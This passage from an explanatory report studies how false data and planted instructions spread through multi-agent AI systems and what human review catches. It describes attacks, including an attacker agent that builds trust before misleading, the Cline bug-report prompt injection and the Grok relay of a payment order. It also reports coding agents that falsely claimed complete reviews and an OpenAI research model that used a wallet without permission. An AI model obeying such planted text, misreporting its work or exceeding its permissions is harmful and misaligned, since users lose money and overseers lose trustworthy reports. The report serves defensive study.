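The first term is the stubborn agent's own opinion, and the second is its influence on the rest. With six agents and ψ = 0.5, they add up to 58%. The corresponding formulas give 31% if everyone talks to everyone and 23% if the stubborn agent is at the edge, assuming agents give equal weight to everyone they hear from. These shares measure something different from the rates in the experiment, but they fall in the same order.

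Adding honest agents helps much less when the attacker is at the centre of the group. If all the agents talk to each other and listen equally, a single attacker's share of the influence shrinks towards zero as the group grows. An attacker at the centre always keeps a share of at least ψ, which measures how far the other agents give up their first view. If ψ is 1, they keep nothing of that view, and a single agent that never changes its view eventually brings the whole group to agree with it.

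Groups of very agreeable agents can also reach a false consensus without an attacker. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how beliefs change when one agent puts them into words and another interprets the text. All four models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, distorted the beliefs, each in its own way. When agents readily gave up their first view, lopsided distortions built up until the group was confident in a wrong answer. Agents that held on to their first view drifted much less.

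An agent that sticks to its first answer will also resist correction when that answer is wrong. Abedini and colleagues therefore tried adjusting how much the agents trusted one another. They scored each agent on ten warm-up questions with known answers, attached the score to its messages, and told the other agents to give more weight to messages with high scores. With GPT-5 mini, this reduced the attacker's success rate from 19% to 2%.

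But when the attacker answered the warm-up questions honestly and began to mislead only afterwards, its success rate rose to 83%, far higher than with no scores. A good record can make a later false claim more dangerous, as happened on Microsoft's platform, where the attacker worked through an agent that others trusted. Updating the scores during the main test, on a random fifth of the questions, reduced the attacker's success rate to 35%, but scoring requires questions whose answers the operator already knows.

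### When discussion corrects an error

Developers often have agents debate a question, hoping they will correct one another. Becker, Wahle and colleagues tested this in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), using groups in which no agent tried to deceive. Three agents discussed questions about common sense, general knowledge or ethics, after zero to three of them had read a false passage. All three ran on the same model, either Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B. None of these is among the strongest models as of December 2026.

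Two agents that have not seen a false passage can outvote one that has, even without discussion. To measure the effect of discussion, the researchers therefore compared each debate with a vote among three separate answers from the same model, exposing as many answers to the false passage as there were exposed agents in the debate.

With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the separate vote. It was worse on the ethics questions, by 7 to 12 percentage points when the debate ended in a vote, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others. The group adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when that agent spoke last (24 to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%). Under one of the two decision rules, the last speaker's answer counted as the group's.

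Majorities of agents that were not misinformed also rarely corrected a misinformed one. In groups of five, only 10 to 36% of misinformed agents that began with a wrong answer had the right one by their last turn.

Discussion did help when two or all three agents had read the false passage. GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B then scored up to 24 points higher than when the agents voted separately, or up to 29 points higher if the last speaker decided. Llama 3.3 70B benefited less consistently. The passage had probably not convinced every agent, and the unconvinced ones could contribute what they had learned in training. They would have much less to contribute on a question such as Boeing's costs in a particular year.

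On the common-sense questions, giving a true passage to one agent brought 48 to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving a false passage to one agent did only 25 to 28% of the harm of giving it to all three. This difference between true and false passages was smaller on the general-knowledge questions, and absent there for GLM-4.7-Flash.

Even so, discussion did not make up for a bad source that all the agents shared. When all three agents had read the false passage, the group's accuracy was 16 to 45 points below that of a single agent that had not read it. The test was severe because it used only passages that both GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B had judged to support the wrong answer, and such passages misled agents more than most others did. Still, the result shows why three agents that agree may deserve less confidence than one if all three relied on the same source.

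A single sentence warning agents that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points in debates that ended in a vote, and by up to 28 under the other decision rule. The warning did not measurably reduce accuracy when the information was true. A verifier agent that listed unsupported claims never improved the result, probably because it ran only after the others had answered.

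A debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, while the separate vote used 900 to 4,800. If an operator expects only a few agents to have bad information, a vote is at least as accurate. However, it is hard to know in advance how many agents have relied on the same source.

### Tracing a claim's ancestry

A record of where each claim came from could supply that information. Xie and colleagues built a layer that keeps such a record while the agents work. It intercepts every message, splits it into single claims and compares each with claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from confirmed ones pass through. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the layer holds back the message and returns it to the sender for correction.

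Many claims do neither, and the layer handles these in one of three modes. The fastest mode labels them as uncertain and forwards them. The balanced mode looks up those from central agents, and the strict mode looks up all of them.

The table shows average results over three frameworks, with three other defences for comparison. A result is safe if it is usable and free of the planted claim.

| Defence | Final result free of the planted claim | Safe result | Tokens per safe result | Seconds per safe result |
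|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Ancestry layer, fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Ancestry layer, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Ancestry layer, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Filter that blocks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Rules on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

In a related test with no defence, only 2% of runs avoided the planted claim. Runs took about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds each, so strict mode uses roughly eight times as many tokens and takes five times as long. The last two defences in the table kept out many false claims but usually stopped the agents from finishing the task.

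Some results in LangGraph were weaker than the averages. The fastest mode kept the planted claim out of only 58% of final results against one kind of attack, and all three modes kept it out of 77% against another.

The fastest mode looks nothing up, so its success must come from comparing claims with earlier ones and labelling those it cannot confirm. This agrees with Jiao and colleagues' finding that labels can stop models from presenting weak claims as established. The layer also has to block the false claims it detects. When Xie and colleagues removed its ability to do so, only 3% of final results were free of the planted claim, although the agents and the layer still used about 35,000 tokens per run.

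The two slower modes checked claims with GPT-4o mini and a knowledge base that the researchers had built. The knowledge base probably contained the evidence needed to reject the planted claims, much as Singh and Pawar's gates had access to the correct figures. A working system would often lack such a reference.

Xie and colleagues used the record to decide whether a claim was confirmed. They did not test whether it could help agents count several copies of a claim as one source. In principle it could do this when 42 agents repeat an accusation, since the record would include the earliest version. It would be less useful against the false auditors, because it would show three accounts making the same claim but not that one person controlled all three.

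## Recorded incidents in deployed systems

Xie and colleagues planted the false claims they studied, so they knew what the claims were and where they started. Investigators of real incidents must work backwards from the damage, often with records missing. The table lists four of the better-documented incidents. Only one involved corrupted data that passed from one AI system to another and caused a loss.

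| Event | Corrupted data | AI agents that handled it | Harm on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional memory planting, reported February 2026 | Preferences in AI assistants' memory | One assistant, over several sessions | None documented |
| Cline release, February 2026 | A bug report, then files used to build software | One, followed by ordinary software | About 4,000 downloads of an altered program |
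| Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | A payment order | Two | Tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000, most of them reportedly returned |
| Associated Press tweet, April 2013 | A news report | None, only trading programs and people | A fall in share prices that lasted minutes |

### Companies that planted recommendations

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to poison AI assistants' memory to promote themselves. Its Defender security researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts written for this purpose by 31 companies, in fields such as finance, health and legal services. The links were typically behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

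The companies were all real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools that their makers advertise as a way to raise a website's standing with AI assistants.

The user could have caught the problem by reading the request when the assistant opened, or by checking the saved memories later. Few people are likely to do either, because someone who wants a summary has no reason to look for a second request.

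Microsoft's research is good evidence of attempts but not of damage. The researchers counted prompts, and did not measure how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many recommendations changed. Their examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier, are hypothetical. They also note that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that they could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour reported earlier.

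The count of attempts is probably too low. It covers links in email, but the same instruction can appear in a web page or a document. Microsoft's published search queries also look for a few typical words, so they would miss a promotion that was worded differently.

### A bug report and an altered release of Cline

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool that had passed 5 million installs by early 2026. On 21 December 2025, its developers added an agent to read and respond to new bug reports on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which is much less capable than the models of December 2026. It could run commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could give it text to read by opening a bug report.

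Khan, a security researcher, found this weakness and described it in *Clinejection* (2026). He reported it privately on 1 January and sent three more messages over the next five weeks, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

By then someone else had exploited the weakness. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) reconstructed the attack from public GitHub records with the help of an AI tool. On 28 January an unknown account opened a bug report whose title contained an instruction for the agent. About five minutes later the account closed the report and changed the title to "user error".

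Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes how such an instruction could lead to an unauthorised release. The agent's workflow shared a store of reusable files with the software that builds Cline's nightly versions, and that software had access to the publishing credentials. An attacker could obtain those credentials by altering the shared files. On 17 February someone used one of the credentials to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed the agent program OpenClaw.

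The altered version stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites a figure of about 4,000 downloads, but the number of machines may be lower because some may have downloaded the program more than once. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no malicious code and no theft of user data, but an attacker could have used the same credential to deliver malware to the same people. Bargury thinks the evidence fits a demonstration of the weakness better than a criminal campaign.

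The attack very likely began when the agent obeyed an instruction planted in the title of a bug report, but this is not certain. Cline writes only of what an attacker "could" do with a bug report, and Khan calls the agent the most obvious way in. Bargury recovered the planted title from an archive, and in Khan's tests on a copy of the project, the agent obeyed a similar instruction every time. But none of the three published a log of the agent obeying the original instruction. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Cline CLI*, says the attack "reportedly" happened.

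Bargury's title refers to three agents (Cline, OpenClaw, and the agent that read bug reports), but only one of them read the planted text. Ordinary software carried out the remaining steps, in which no model or person assessed the files.

People had several chances to stop the attack. Khan first reported the problem 27 days before the planted title. After removing the agent, Cline's staff tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong one. The management page they used to check their work showed no active credentials because it did not display the one still in use. On 10 February Khan passed on an anonymous warning that stolen credentials still worked, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all. Much like Singh and Pawar's reviewer, the staff who checked had a record that looked complete but could not see what it was supposed to describe.

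Cline now tests whether a cancelled credential still works, and each release carries a provenance record that links it to its source code. In its account of the incident, Cline does not explain how anyone noticed the false release.

### A payment order relayed by Grok

In May 2026 an attacker used one AI system's output to make another send money. Grok is the chatbot on the social network X, and Bankrbot carries out cryptocurrency transactions in response to public posts. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker posted a disguised message, Grok replied publicly with a plain-English version that tagged Bankrbot, and Bankrbot treated the reply as an order.

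Bankrbot sent 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB from a wallet linked to Grok. In *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which keeps a public monitor of AI incidents, values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000 and treats the loss as actual harm, not just a risk.

Bankrbot needed to check whose request Grok was repeating. Checking the sender would not have helped, because the reply did come from Grok. None of the published accounts mentions a person who approved the payment, and requiring someone to confirm large transfers would probably have stopped it. A person could also have controlled the wallet's permissions, which the attacker widened beforehand, according to ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* (2026). The same account reports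 that 80% of the money was returned after people identified and contacted the attacker. On its estimate of $175,000, the lasting loss was about $35,000.

The evidence is weaker than for Cline. The attacker's post has disappeared, so CryptoSlate could not examine it and relied partly on other people's posts. The payment is less doubtful, because anyone can see transfers on a public blockchain. That is probably also how people noticed the loss.

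### The false Associated Press tweet

Automated systems acted on false data long before language models could use tools. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. In *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*, Baldauf and Mollner (2016) followed the reaction second by second on the Toronto Stock Exchange. The tweet appeared at 13:07:50 New York time, and a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by just under 1% in a little over two minutes.

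At 13:10:02 an Associated Press journalist tweeted that hackers had sent the message. Four seconds later, a correspondent in the White House basement wrote that the account seemed to have been hacked. Prices recovered about as quickly as they had fallen. The Associated Press (2013) issued its official correction at 13:12.

It is still unclear whether people or programs made the first trades. In *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013), the market analyst Eric Hunsader says that high-frequency trading firms, whose programs can react within milliseconds, did not respond until 15 seconds after the tweet. He therefore thinks people started the selling and programs designed to follow the market then joined in. *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013) instead reports that a program searching the news for certain words started the selling, perhaps at a fairly small firm that regulators had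 not identified.

The 15-second delay is inconclusive, since a small firm's program could be much slower than those of high-frequency traders. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* argues that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the algorithms make cause and effect difficult to establish.

Many programs did not need to read the tweet. A program that sells when prices fall was acting on a real price that had fallen because of false information. Checking that price against the exchange's records would have confirmed that it was correct.

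The S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value, according to Fox Business' *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack*. That figure is the fall in the combined market price of all shares in the index, most of which nobody sold. People who sold at low prices and did not buy back before the recovery had lasting losses. In *Meltdown Moments*, Chilton (2013), then a commissioner at the US derivatives regulator, thought that high-frequency traders had probably made money on both the fall and the recovery.

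Baldauf and Mollner measured part of this. Trading firms keep standing offers to buy and sell, and fast firms can withdraw an offer before somebody trades at an outdated price. In the moments after the tweet, a faster firm earned about 0.79 Canadian dollars a second more from such offers than a slower one. If that rate held for the 140 seconds they studied, the difference was about 110 Canadian dollars per firm on one exchange. They valued the trades at prices from just before the correction, so the estimate doesn't show who was better off once the market had recovered.

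Anyone who waited for a second source before trading would have avoided the error. Exchanges and trading programs also had automatic limits, but Baldauf and Mollner note that the fall was probably too small to trigger them. The correction came within minutes because the claim was public and people inside the White House could see that it was false. Nobody is in a similar position to spot a wrong figure inside a company's private chain.

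### Demonstrations and attacks

News reports often use the same words for a researcher's test and a real attack. The headline of Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, refers to "four July attacks", but all four were research. In one, Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's email, documents and calendar. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) calls a test by Zenity Labs an "incident". The researchers started from one agent on Amazon's cloud service and gained access to every other agent on the same platform in that account and region, and they could alter those agents' memories.

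These tests reveal weaknesses in real products, but they had no victims. The false accusation on Microsoft's internal platform was also a demonstration because researchers triggered it, even though the platform was live.

A demonstration can lead to an attack within weeks. Khan tested his method in early January on a publicly visible copy of Cline's code, and Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found the method there. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* describes a similar weakness that researchers found in Anthropic's software for running Claude on GitHub, and cites the Cline attack as evidence that the danger is practical.

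Other real incidents involved agents but no corrupted data. In October 2026, *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reported that a bot had revealed a chief executive's actual bank balances to colleagues after several agents shared one cloud computer. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved, but it covers damage by agents in general, not specifically false data passed along a chain.

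Even the Grok case only partly matches the experiments, because the second system received an unauthorised order rather than false information. Singh and Pawar studied a failure in which several AI agents build on a wrong figure until someone acts on it, and this did not happen in any of the four events.

### Why the record is incomplete

The small number of cases is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because the recorded ones were easy to notice. Cline's users found a program they had not asked for, tokens disappeared from a wallet, and in 2013 the whole market moved. But a report with a wrong sales figure looks like any other. A client who loses money after reading it may blame the market or their own judgement and never learn that an agent swapped two digits.

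Even when somebody notices the harm, the evidence may be gone. The attacker's bug report and GitHub account no longer exist. Bargury recovered the bug report's title only because an independent archive had copied it, and could not recover the attacker's program files. Private chains have no outside archive, so if a company keeps only the final report and not the messages between agents, its staff can tell that a figure is wrong but not which agent introduced it.

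Companies also have limited duties to disclose such errors. Reporting laws mostly cover specific harms, such as leaks of personal data, and a firm that finds a wrong figure in its own work can often correct it privately. Voluntary disclosure can be slow. An OpenAI research model used a cryptocurrency test wallet without permission on 26 June 2026, and the public learned of it in October (Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*). That case involved one agent, no corrupted data and tokens with little real value, so OpenAI had less to lose by describing it than a company whose clients had acted on false figures.

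Security companies such as Microsoft and Cyera have an incentive to report problems because they sell protection against them, and they choose what to count. Public attention may therefore go mainly to attacks that a product can detect, such as planted instructions, and much less to ordinary mistakes that agents pass on.

Incident databases inherit these gaps because they rely heavily on news coverage, and they can also add errors. Two articles listed in the AI Incident Database for the Grok case give different amounts, $150,000 and about $200,000. The summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), which a model wrote from a press article, gives the number of companies as more than 50, but Microsoft found 31 companies and 50 prompts. The summary also states that the instructions led to biased recommendations, an effect Microsoft did not measure.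 These mistakes may have come from the article or from the model, and a reader who has only the summary cannot detect them.

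## What a human reviewer would catch

Requiring a person's approval would probably have stopped the Grok payment, but Cline's staff checked their credentials and still missed one that worked. Whether human review helps depends on whether it is meant to detect errors, stop irreversible actions, shorten the time an error continues, or make someone accountable for the result.

### Which of these jobs need a person

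Detecting an error requires something to compare the output with. A program can make the comparison if the reference is a number in a filing. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed multi-agent runs and recorded which controls could have exposed each fault. A separate model that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have exposed the fault in 74% of runs, and human review could have in 33%. But these figures are judgments by the model that annotated the runs, and nobody repeated the runs with the controls in place. Automated review can also be incomplete. In a study that Wang and colleagues cite, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap.

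*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that human review is no real control if the reviewer receives the wrong evidence or arrives after the change that matters. Software can pause an action before it takes effect and enforce simple limits, such as refusing payments to accounts not on an approved list. It can also prevent some mistakes without human review. In another test that Wang and colleagues cite, adding a unique identifier to every write request, so that the receiving system could recognise repeats, cut duplicated actions from 28% to 4%. A human reviewer is most useful when a rule can't settle the case, such as when a genuine supplier has changed banks.

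How long an error runs depends mainly on how many outputs somebody or something checks, and here software has a large advantage.

A program can record who authorised a payment, but it can't be answerable for the payment, because it can't be sued or dismissed. A manager can be, but that doesn't require reading each output, or even opening the chain's reports. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* puts it, "Oversight can stop an action; governance makes an organization answer for it."

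### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what people miss. In the study, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning that it passed those tests but broke one of the written requirements. Participants were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read the requirements and the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

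They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They rated their confidence in their solution 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect. Their confidence was nearly as high for missed defects as for fixed ones, so a company could not use it to decide which approvals to recheck.

Few of the misses came from people who did nothing. The researchers followed each of the 71 cases through the steps from a check to a repair.

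| Step | Cases that reached it |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect by reading and editing the code directly. The largest loss came between the first two steps, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Five participants produced evidence that exposed a defect but did not realise what it meant.

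Programmers with more Python skill fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Detection also varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall average of 39% is a poor guide to how often people catch any particular kind of error.

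The participants may have tried less hard than they would at work, and one said that the tasks felt low-stakes. But other conditions made errors easier to catch. Each task was small, the requirements were always available, and four of the six tasks began with faulty code, so participants were often reminded that the agent could be wrong. A person who approves the four-agent financial report without the filing has much less information for finding errors.

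### A clearer display that caught no more errors

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing reviewers how an agent reached its answer helps them. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and lists its steps with screenshots.

In the opening study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent estimated a ticket price it could not find. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

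The researchers then compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants correctly judged 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the designs. People who approved a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In a chain, a sensible plan is weak evidence that the result is correct, since every agent in the financial report also followed one.

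For the last study, the researchers built a display that listed each requirement and assumption and linked it to the relevant screenshot. In tasks run on GPT-5, participants judged 77% of answers correctly with this display and 73% with the ordinary one. The published averages imply that this small gain came from participants rejecting fewer correct answers. With either display, they approved 11 of 24 wrong answers. The new display also made them more confident when they approved a wrong answer (4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6). The annotations were based on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met appeared with a green tick.

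### Automation bias and fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on this bias and related problems. A reviewer who sees the agent's answer before forming an opinion is more likely to agree with it. People who must approve one request after another stop reading them closely, which developers call approval fatigue. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a long-term problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in on the rare occasions when it fails.

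Mitchell and colleagues argue that people still need to oversee agents because developers build agents to handle tasks nobody has specified step by step, so no test before release can cover every sequence of actions. Some actions are also hard or impossible to reverse. These are good reasons to check an agent while it runs, but they don't show that a person has to make every check. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automatic checks for properties that need no judgement.

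Their stronger claim is that overseeing agents weakens the skills that oversight requires. Most of the evidence is self-reported or concerns people who use AI for other work. Dissanayake and colleagues saw the opposite over a single session. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after learning which of their earlier solutions had failed. An experiment that short can't show what happens over months, but it suggests that feedback on missed errors helps.

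Poor review may also corrupt training data. Developers often train models on signals of users' approval. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired reviewers approve summaries because they are easy to skim, training could reward such summaries and make later errors harder to notice. They present this as a possible feedback loop and did not measure it.

Their proposed remedies include having reviewers record their own answer before they see the agent's, rotating people between tasks, and planting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them. Dissanayake and colleagues' results hint at how often an organisation might need to plant one. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

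Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a plan the person may not have followed. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They answer that explanations can increase misplaced trust, and the green ticks in Magentic-UI's new display may be an example. The third is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making models do what people intend. They doubt that any agent will be free of failures. Even an agent built to do what people intend can also produce wrong results if its source is corrupted.

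### How common human review is

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who build agents, covering 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their system took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Of the 31 who described how they evaluate outputs, 74% used human checks, 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Many used more than one method.

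The researchers also interviewed 20 teams. Two of them had a model score its confidence in each output, sent the doubtful outputs to experts and gave people a random sample of the rest. Another team let its agent recommend repairs to computer systems but had engineers carry them out.

These figures probably overstate how often a person checks the data that agents pass on. An intervention after ten steps may just be the user's next request. Nearly all the systems served people directly, and only about 5 of 67 mainly served other software, in which case nobody would normally read the output. The researchers found participants largely through their own networks and events for agent developers. They collected the data between April and November 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3. They caution against reading the results as fixed estimates of how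 common each practice is.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a more recent interview study of software developers, found that they mostly reviewed the agent's work afterwards and did little monitoring in real time. Many also set limits and agreed a plan before the agent started. According to Mitchell and colleagues, developers in that study also took shortcuts, such as trusting the agent to follow the plan and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

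### How long a corrupted store could go unnoticed

When people check only a sample, errors reach customers before anyone finds the cause. Suppose a chain completes 1,000 tasks a day and a corrupted retrieval store spoils 5% of them. At the end of each day, a person reads 20 outputs chosen at random and spots half of the bad ones among them.

Each output in the sample then has a 5% chance of being bad and a 50% chance of being recognised if it is, so the chance of a catch is 2.5%. The chance of at least one catch in a day is

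1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)²⁰ = 1 − 0.975²⁰ = 39.7%

and the first catch comes after an average of 1 / 0.397 = 2.5 days. By then the chain has produced about 126 bad outputs. If an attacker has disguised the errors so well that the person recognises only 5% of them, the daily chance falls to 4.9% and the average wait rises to about 20 days. In more than a fifth of such cases, the person would still have found nothing after 30 days.

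| Who checks | Outputs checked per day | Bad outputs recognised | Average time to first catch | Bad outputs by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, ordinary errors | 20 | 50% | 2.5 days | 126 |
| Person, disguised errors | 20 | 5% | 20.5 days | 1,024 |
| Person, disguised errors, larger sample | 40 | 5% | 10.5 days | 525 |
| Program, disguised errors | 1,000 | 5% | 0.4 days | 20 |

The last row assumes a program that is as bad at recognising errors as the person but checks every output as soon as it is finished. It catches its first error after an average of 400 outputs. But if it also wrongly flags 1% of the 950 good outputs, staff will receive nine or ten false alarms and two or three real ones a day, and may start to ignore it.

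The calculation assumes that outputs go wrong independently of one another and that the reviewer's chance of recognising each bad output doesn't depend on whether they recognised the others. A corrupted store is likely to break the second assumption because it puts the same false statement into many outputs. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance the reviewer knows enough to recognise the statement as false, and that if they do, they recognise it every time. The average detection rate is still 50%, but the reviewer first catches the statement after 1.6 days in half of cases and never catches it in the rest, however many outputs they read. A program can fail in the same way, and one that checks outputs against the corrupted store would approve them all.

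Catching the first error also doesn't end the damage. A person who finds one wrong figure may correct it and move on without suspecting the store. In 29 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or tool flagged a deviation, but no response fully removed the false information. Someone must trace the error to the store, repair the store and find the customers who received the other bad outputs, most of which won't have been in the sample.

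An operator needs to know whether its reviewers recognise 50% of errors or 5%, because that difference matters far more than doubling the sample they review. The operator could estimate the rate by planting errors, but the estimate will be too high if planted errors are easier to recognise than real corruption.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets oversight rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or to assess people's creditworthiness. A chain that writes company reports for investors would probably not count as high-risk.

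The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override or reverse its output and bring it to a safe stop. Developers must also supply the system to the organisation that uses it in a form that enables these people to remain aware of automation bias. The oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

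Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The closest it comes is for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, where two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Confirming separately makes the second person less likely to copy the first.

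The duty to make people aware of automation bias may achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on AI providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Dissanayake and colleagues' results support this concern. Participants knew that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code, but they still missed most of the silent defects.

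Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which would include accidental corruption. For high-risk systems that keep learning after release, developers must also eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's possibly biased outputs influence its later inputs. It is unclear whether this rule covers an agent that saves memories but whose parameters never change, although false memories can create the same kind of loop.

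The article also calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, which it describes as an attack on the training data. A false entry in a retrieval store or an agent's memory doesn't fit that description well, but it may still fall under the article's broader duty to resist outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its outputs.

Neither article applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them, partly because technical standards were late. The law firm Cooley notes that the regulation took effect on 27 July. Leaseurope, which represents Europe's leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

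### Can people keep pace with agents?

Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce plans, tool calls and results faster than people can meaningfully review them. Participants in the coding study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed a silent defect, and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. At 10.8 minutes each, reviewing the hypothetical chain's 1,000 outputs would take 180 hours, or a full day's work for more than 22 people. This is only an illustration, because those minutes included working with the agent to write the code. But a company that paid for that much review would lose much of the saving it wanted from the agents.

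A human could review only actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to clients. There are far fewer of these, and the check comes before the harm. But the corruption usually enters earlier, in a step that looks harmless. If an agent saves the wrong bank details for a supplier to memory, the mistake is easy to reverse at the time. A person who approves the payment weeks later sees only a familiar name and an account number. The approval request would need to show where the account number came from and when it last changed.

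Sampling takes less work, but it protects future customers more than present ones, since 98% of the outputs in the example go out unread. Choosing the sample well can reduce the work. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's outputs and 29.6% of the other's. Perhaps the second system better indicated which outputs were doubtful. Such signals are less useful when the data store is corrupted, because a clear but false record gives an agent no reason to mark its output as doubtful. Teams that send doubtful cases to experts therefore also need to check a random sample of the confident ones, as the two teams in Pan and colleagues' interviews did.

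Reviewers who have the sources could still miss an error like the Boeing figure. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study, participants had links to the evidence and could browse the web, but they approved 11 of 24 wrong answers. They often checked the parts that were easy to confirm, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Asking reviewers to compare one named figure with one named line might work better than asking them to review the whole answer, though none of these studies tested it.

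A program can compare figures like these in every report, leaving people to judge whether the source itself is genuine. Wang and Mannby's most convincing forgeries misled even strong models, and a person who read only the same files might do no better. But a person can call the supplier on a number the company already had and ask whether the bank account has changed.
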